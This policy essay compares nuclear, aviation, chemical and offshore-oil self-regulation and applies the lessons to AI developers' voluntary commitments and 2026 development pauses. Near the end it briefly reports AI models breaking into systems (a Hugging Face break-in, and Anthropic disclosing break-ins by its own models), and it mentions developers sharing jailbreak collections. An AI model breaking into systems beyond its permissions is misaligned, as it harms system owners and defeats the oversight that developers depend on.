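American nuclear plants became far more reliable. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant had a capacity factor of 63 per cent, meaning that it generated 63 per cent of the electricity it would have produced by running at full power all year. It also had six automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91 per cent and most plants had no scrams in a year. Radiation doses to workers and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

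It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules and the operators gained experience with their reactors. Weak plants also closed, which raises an industry's average even if no other plant improves. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' teams most of the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by NEI, the industry's trade association, covers the two decades to 2020 and credits INPO, but also the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that focus on the largest risks.

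Changes in ownership provide a better test of one rival explanation. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors' safety records before and after the change with those of reactors that stayed with the utilities. This comparison controls for industry-wide trends, such as new NRC rules, and for INPO's general influence, because both groups were members throughout.

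An earlier version of the study, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, found 17 per cent fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, 46 per cent fewer fires and 35 per cent fewer serious enforcement actions at the reactors that changed hands, despite widespread fears that the new owners would cut corners. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the data rule out even moderate increases. Output also rose, by 10 percentage points according to a study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites. Since only half the reactors changed hands, that would account for roughly five points of the industry's 28-point rise in capacity factor.

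The likely explanation is that a competitive plant loses all the profit on the electricity it fails to sell, while a regulated utility could pass some of the cost of a shutdown to its customers. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple scram at about $10 million. A large part of nuclear safety therefore pays for itself, which helped both INPO and the new owners.

A catastrophe is different because most of the harm falls on other people. In a summary of her work for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that nobody can measure the risk of one directly, so she has to assume it rises and falls with the smaller events she can count. She also thinks the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, because the threat of closure makes carelessness expensive. An owner already planning to close a plant might therefore skip repairs.

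### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

Corrosion at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, cast doubt on the assumption that small events track the risk of a large one. In early 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years despite INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections. Before workers found it, it had caused no emergency shutdowns and hardly affected output.

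INPO calls the event a defining moment for the industry and attributes it partly to a poor safety culture at the plant. It sent every plant a set of recommendations, had its teams check that plants carried them out, and in 2005 made safety culture the foundation of its performance objectives. The response shows how quickly a lesson can spread through a body to which the whole industry belongs. But INPO had already existed for more than 20 years when the hole was discovered, and it made these changes only afterwards.

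INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether its inspectors should have caught such problems. It has also kept some of the regulator's warnings from the public. Around 1990, the NRC published about 90 notices a year to alert plants to possible safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The utilities still got the warnings, and the public could still read the individual plants' reports of what had happened, but the public could not learn that the NRC thought other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

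Private inspection can also replace the public inspection it was meant to supplement. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, although GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in 1991. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO's influence over its members depends partly on the NRC, whose inspections he proposes to reduce.

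### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines share safety information differently. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same airport six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic writes to NASA about what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call back for details, then remove anything that would identify the person. They send alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public, searchable database. The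 FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. It also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

This arrangement protects the person who reports and still makes the lesson public. INPO keeps both private, but the aviation example suggests that it could publish more without losing all its members' candour. The comparison isn't exact, because a plant is much easier to recognise from an anonymous report than a pilot is.

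American airlines also pool data from flight recorders and staff reports. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government use accident and incident data to choose precautions. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits much of the fall in aviation risk to such cooperation and to an understanding that airlines don't compete on safety. According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent in the decade to 2008. As with INPO, one can't separate the effect of cooperation from the effects of better equipment and public rules, especially since the regulator belongs to the team.

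### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A new aircraft needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, but the agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part itself. It therefore lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but they work for the company that needs the approval, usually soon.

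Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, which included new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

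In its 2020 report on the crashes, the House of Representatives' transportation committee described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly. He judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. By then Congress had passed a law that gave the FAA more say over who does the delegated work and banned companies from interfering with it.

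An INPO inspector has a conflict of interest too, since the people he rates today may inspect his own plant next year. But his employer would suffer from an accident at the plant he is inspecting and gains little if the plant passes. A strict check by a Boeing employee, in contrast, could delay Boeing's most important product.

### What AI consortia can borrow

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary programmes can be useful in AI, because developers have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks, and that such programmes need not burden firms excessively. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review,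 finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about adapting proven methods.

The argument from expertise applies well to AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that developers have exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) under their agreement to share safety information. Airlines pool data in a similar way. They fly the same types of aircraft, so when one airline finds a fault, the others can use that information directly. Each AI developer builds its own models, but a jailbreak that works on one will often work on another.

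AI developers would find peer inspection harder to copy. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly, so an inspector from another state was not a competitor. INPO's members kept sharing after some of their markets opened to competition, but they all sell the same product, electricity. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would see the methods OpenAI hopes to use to beat Google. A consortium could employ permanent inspectors instead, but they would gradually lose touch with current practice, which is why INPO borrows staff.

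Inspectors also need to agree on what to look for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation's incident reporting as a useful model, but notes that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. A developer may release several models in the 17 months between two INPO visits. AI also has no equivalent of the scram, an event that every company counts in the same way and every owner wants to avoid.

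The claim that the burden would be light is more doubtful. Much of what INPO asks for saves the utility money, whereas a safeguard against misuse may bring an AI developer no revenue. Nuclear power's record therefore offers less evidence that peer pressure can make companies bear a net cost for the sake of outsiders.

Confidential reporting needs to offer different protections in AI than in aviation. Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so can protect their licences. AI researchers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employers, so protection from dismissal or lawsuits would be more useful to them. The lessons from their reports should still be made public. CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a comment on a proposed AI incident system, accepts that there are good reasons to withhold some information but objects to treating a company's embarrassment as one of them.

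The certification of the 737 MAX is the closest parallel to current practice in AI, where developers' own employees run many of the safety tests on their models. Those employees face release dates, as Boeing's did, and in the United States no agency has to approve a model before release. The history of the 737 MAX's software also suggests that test results should not be relied on for long if the developer keeps changing the model. Developers would need to tell outside testers about every significant change, including those made after testing ends.

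Finally, every operator belonged to INPO, which was backed by an agency that could close their plants. By contrast, xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum has no government oversight, according to Lawfare. Even INPO is struggling to enrol newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the start-ups, thought it was too early to commit fully before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

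## Industry codes in chemicals and offshore oil, and what separates success from failure

The American chemical industry also wrote its own safety rules after a disaster, but it left out most of what gave INPO its power. In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American industry's main response was Responsible Care, a code adopted in October 1989 by its largest trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council). Many companies never joined the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for nuclear power.

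### What Responsible Care required

Chemical companies had discovered that they shared a reputation. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study meant to inform AI standards, describes surveys by Dow Canada in the early 1980s. People who lived within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by their opinion of the whole industry. From 1980 to 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Bhopal disaster also gave insurers an excuse to turn away businesses with chemical operations, even harmless ones, according to a 1985 report quoted in Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*.

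*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives the fullest description of the early code. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes of practice. The six codes contained more than 100 management practices and covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health and safety, distribution, and customers' safe use of products.

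These practices required companies to take certain actions but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Each year a member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for doing so. It had only recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association hoped that executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers. It was cautious partly because antitrust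 law restricts how far competitors may go in punishing one another.

Outside checks came more than a decade later. When the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, reported his findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme with third-party verification. Independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The main studies of the code use data from 2001 or earlier, so they show what it achieved when companies assessed themselves.

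### Who joined, and what happened to emissions

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report how much of certain chemicals they release. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same business.

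The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more, even compared with similar firms. A heavy polluter might join because it can learn the most from its peers, or because membership makes it look respectable. Economists call the second case adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the least desirable members. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), and concluded that a real threat of expulsion helps keep such firms out.

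Members had high emissions, and they don't seem to have led the industry in reducing them. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2. In a separate test, members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test was weak because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down. They also noted that members might have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

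The main difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly with or without a code. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the plant's emissions. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing else there has changed.

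The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership in the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase is equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

The 15.9 per cent is the gap between what members emitted and what the economists think they would have emitted without the code, not a rise in their pollution over time. According to the earlier draft, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent at non-members'. Members had started out dirtier and may have had more easy reductions to make. The 15.9 per cent estimate is sensitive to the method. The draft used a smaller sample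 and found no significant average effect, with plausible values from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. All the studies found that the code cut emissions little, if at all, but the evidence that it increased them is weaker.

A code could make pollution worse by protecting its members from outside pressure. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. If regulators and campaigners also leave members alone, managers have less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

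### Why accidents may have fallen when emissions did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3 per cent reduction.

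That figure needs some caution, because members' plants had more accidents than non-members', at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study. The 69 per cent reduction is measured against an estimate that, without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members. Members' plants differed in size and in the hazards they handled, so some gap is likely, but this one is very large. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents alone is not significant.

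The estimate depends on another instrumental variable. Federal law was forcing firms to cut certain hazardous air pollutants, and a firm that emitted a lot of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The economists assume that this had no direct effect on accidents, since a device that cleans exhaust gases doesn't stop a worker falling or a tank exploding. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, they estimated that the code prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of about 30 per cent measured against members' actual rate. Matching can't correct for differences missing from the data, so it would understate the benefit if members' plants were more dangerous in unrecorded ways. The code probably reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

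Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with emissions to how much each improvement was worth to the company. They value the property damage from an accident at $26 million. Even if the code prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, the average member would save about $170,000 a year at each plant, before counting lawsuits and insurance. This estimate may be too high, because some of the accidents in the data probably injured workers without destroying much equipment. Managers could also improve safety by paying closer attention, and workers had good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions often required expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, so a company might gain little from the spending.

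We would expect this result if a firm's stake in avoiding harm matters. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and injures its staff, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on people nearby, who may never be able to prove what made them ill. The two studies cover the same industry, code and years, with no outside checks in either case, which makes this better evidence than a comparison between chemicals and nuclear power. But preventing accidents was also cheaper than cutting toxic emissions, so the studies can't separate the effect of a larger benefit to the firm from that of a lower cost.

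Public rules might also help explain why members did better. While the industry was writing its code, Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act that would require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe could happen, and write a prevention plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that these duties had much in common with Responsible Care. The law also applied to non-members, so it can't by itself explain the difference, but it could have made the code more useful by giving firms another reason to follow it.

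Most of the accidents in the data were also far smaller than Bhopal. A plant's owner bears much of the loss when a fire injures four workers, but only a fraction when a gas cloud kills thousands of neighbours. The studies therefore support relying on a code for ordinary accidents more than for catastrophes. An AI developer likewise bears more of the loss from a faulty product, which is more like a plant fire, than from misuse, which is more like emissions.

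### Calmer investors

Barnett and King's study of share prices suggests why companies valued a code that did so little about pollution. They examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved from their expected values over five days. The sample contained 735 firms.

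Before Bhopal, an accident at one chemical firm cut the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1 per cent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the code began, the loss was negligible. Firms therefore had a financial stake in one another's safety, but it shrank once the industry had a code.

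The improvement came mainly from accidents at members' plants, which did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Barnett and King think the code helped companies explain their risks to the public in advance and respond quickly when something went wrong. Members were no better protected than non-members from an accident elsewhere, so a firm could free ride by staying out.

Other things changed after 1989. Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply stopped thinking about Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect. They also controlled for the number of injuries, whether anyone died, and the size of the firms. Their model explains only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in share prices, which is unsurprising because so much other news affects share prices in any given week.

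If accidents really had become rarer, investors had good reason to worry less. On emissions, however, members benefited from a better reputation without improving faster than other firms. King and Lenox contrast this with a fishery, where fishermen who agree to catch less protect the fish they depend on. Chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what the public believes instead of what its members do. This kind of success may even weaken a code, because firms have less reason to police one another once a rival's accident no longer costs them money.

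King is more positive about the later version of Responsible Care. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party verification and set up a system for disciplining members. He cites later research in which members were more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. King credits his own work with helping to bring about these reforms, so he is not a neutral judge of them. Certification can also fail badly, and Bowen (2017), in *Marking Their Own Homework*, cites Rana Plaza, a clothing factory in Bangladesh that collapsed, killing many people, although an industry scheme had certified it.

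### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, sank the Deepwater Horizon rig and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion. Its rivals also suffered, because the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months. Each company, and the industry as a whole, therefore had a large stake in preventing a blowout, but this did not prevent one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of crew members at Transocean, the rig's owner, from a few weeks before the accident. Of those surveyed, 46 per cent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

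In January 2011, the presidential commission that investigated the spill recommended stronger public regulation and an industry safety institute that would audit companies and enforce high standards. It modeled the institute mainly on INPO, although Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the proposal as a copy of Responsible Care. The commission insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), because API lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing tougher safety rules.

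The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as part of API. The Center writes guidance, collects incident data from its members and accredits the audit firms that oil companies hire. INPO, by contrast, sends its own teams to rate each company. The Center also has no equivalent of INPO's yearly ratings meeting and no insurer like NEIL backing it. Federal rules adopted in 2013 gave the audits some legal force by requiring offshore operators to have their safety management systems audited by accredited firms, so most of the compulsion comes from the government.

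The oil industry would have found INPO hard to copy in any case. Oil companies, unlike most of INPO's founding members, compete with one another, and they guard their technology. An offshore well also involves an operator, a rig owner and several contractors, so it can be unclear whose conduct an inspector should judge. Nobody seems to have measured the Center's effect on accidents the way economists have for Responsible Care.

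### Comparing the industries

The table compares these cases with nuclear power and aviation. It lists accidents and emissions in the chemical industry separately because firms had such different stakes in them. The entries for chemicals describe the code before certification.

| Case | Firms' stake | Number of firms | Ease of observing conduct | Private sanctions | Public backstop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
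| Nuclear power since 1979 | Very large, and shared | A few dozen at most | High for INPO's inspectors, low for the public | Ratings, pressure on executives, risk to insurance | NRC can fine owners or close plants | Much safer, but INPO's part in this is uncertain |
| Airlines' sharing of safety data | Large, and partly shared | Dozens | High, through flight recorders and staff reports | Few | FAA licenses airlines and pilots | Far fewer deaths, with several likely causes |
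| Certification of the 737 MAX | Very large for Boeing | One | High for Boeing, low for the FAA | None from other firms | FAA approval, with much of the checking delegated to Boeing | Two crashes |
| Chemical accidents | Large for ordinary accidents | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | Moderate, since serious accidents are reported | Embarrassment; no expulsions | Federal inspections and fines | Probably fewer accidents |
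| Chemical emissions | Small | As above | Moderate, through a public register of self-reported figures | As above | Legal limits on some chemicals | No faster improvement, and possibly slower |
| Offshore oil before 2010 | Very large, and shared | Dozens, plus contractors | Low, on remote rigs | Almost none | A weak federal regulator | Deepwater Horizon |
| Offshore oil since 2011 | Very large, and shared | As above | Better, through audits | Weak | Compulsory audits and a reorganised regulator | Unknown |

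Having a lot to lose is not enough to make a company careful. Boeing lost more than $20 billion because of the 737 MAX, and BP lost about three times as much in the Gulf. Both companies had that much at stake before their accidents and still weren't careful enough. A shared stake isn't enough to make an industry police itself, either. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more market value than the company at fault. American carmakers still never created anything like INPO.

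It is much harder to tell whether a stake is necessary. No case in the table succeeded without one, which fits the argument in Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees's *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997) that self-regulation can work where an industry's interests largely coincide with the public's. Where the two are far apart, Gunningham and Rees thought it naive to rely on firms' goodwill unless outside pressure brings the interests closer together. The contrast between chemical accidents and emissions supports this view.

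But these cases are a biased sample. Nash surveyed trade associations' environmental codes and found that associations had imposed them only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Firms in those industries share an interest in repairing a bad reputation. Few codes come from industries without such a shared interest, so we can't observe whether codes would fail there.

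Whether a stake is necessary also depends on what counts as one. Lawmakers want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so the more useful definition for them covers only the harm that an accident does to the firm itself. Under that definition, a stake may not be necessary, because a public authority can supply the motive instead. If the definition also includes fines and the threat of new laws, almost anything that makes a firm behave well is a stake, and the claim that one is necessary is nearly true by definition.

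The cases are also too few to tell which of the other features matter. Even if each of the five features in the table were either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and the table has only seven rows. Rees attributed INPO's success partly to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them, and the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear power had all three advantages, so we can't tell from its history whether it would have succeeded with only two.

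King argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that a programme needs credible sanctions, sophisticated outsiders, open information and third-party verification to do what it promises. The accident study casts some doubt on this, because Responsible Care seems to have made plants safer when it still had no verification and few sanctions. King's conditions may be necessary only where a precaution costs the firm more than the firm gains from it. If so, regulators could give the industry more freedom over hazards that mainly hurt the firm, and concentrate their inspectors on those that mainly hurt other people.

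Jodi Short and Michael Toffel offer better evidence on the public backstop in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), because they compared individual facilities instead of whole industries. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government that they would look for and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they wanted to placate the regulator more than to change.

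These promises were made to a government agency, so the results may not fully apply to an industry's own code. They suggest that regular inspection makes self-regulation work better, and that promises made under threat are less reliable than they appear. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, which is a serious drawback in a system that relies on every firm to police itself.

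## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

The factory owners in Short and Toffel's study made their promises to an agency with inspectors, but when AI developers began making safety promises to governments in 2023, no agency had the job of checking whether they kept them. Developers have made several more promises since, and some of those have become expensive to keep.

### What the developers promised

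In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, and report what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

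The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that merely matched the best one available. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting.

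It was unclear how long the commitments would last. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments they had made to the outgoing Biden administration (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and has an interest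 in their success.

The Frontier Model Forum helps its members carry out these promises. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month as the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It runs the agreement on sharing safety information and publishes technical reports on how to put a safety framework into practice.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

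Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or has a programme to detect spies and thieves on its staff. They looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

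The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple the lowest, with 4.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. Far fewer could show that they had done things with less commercial appeal. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports cannot add up to that much.)

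A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of the scores are probably too low, because a company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. Half the companies also scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation there, because a reward scheme is of little use unless outsiders know about it.

Other scores may be too high. The study relied on the companies' own statements and gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

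The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. Scores differed more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. All six members had signed in July, but the seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large developer near the frontier, with staff to write safety documents and public demand for them. Membership also raised scores directly because it counted as evidence of sharing information about risks, but this affected only one of the 30 questions.

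In the early years of Responsible Care, by contrast, members of the chemical association polluted more than similar firms outside it. The comparison is too favorable to the AI developers, because the chemical studies used emissions figures that plants had to report by law, whereas Wang and colleagues could measure only what companies chose to say about themselves.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed developers' behaviour. There are no earlier scores to compare, and a developer that tested its models for dangerous abilities in 2024 might have done so anyway. The study shows at most that, at the end of 2024, the public had evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised.

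### Promises to stop

The most expensive promise a developer can make is to stop training a model or not to release it. In METR's comparison of the twelve safety frameworks, which is more recent than the study by Wang and colleagues, nine frameworks included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. That is a serious gap, because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed.

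The strength of the wording varied too. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached the highest risk level and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI's framework set out the thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

METR recorded what the frameworks contained, not whether the companies followed them. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the companies still write the frameworks, and all twelve included provisions for updating them. A company can therefore change a promise it finds too burdensome before having to keep it.

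Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relied more on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

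The example of the five developers shows why a company might want such a condition. A firm that takes an expensive precaution alone loses money, and if it also falls behind less careful rivals, the public may be no safer. But every developer in a close race can make this argument, and that is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions. The policy newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

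### The pauses of 2026

The title was premature, because both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within six months. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, so OpenAI seems to have kept this promise. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began to release the model two days later, but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI itself judged that these precautions were good enough.

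After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also suspended some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

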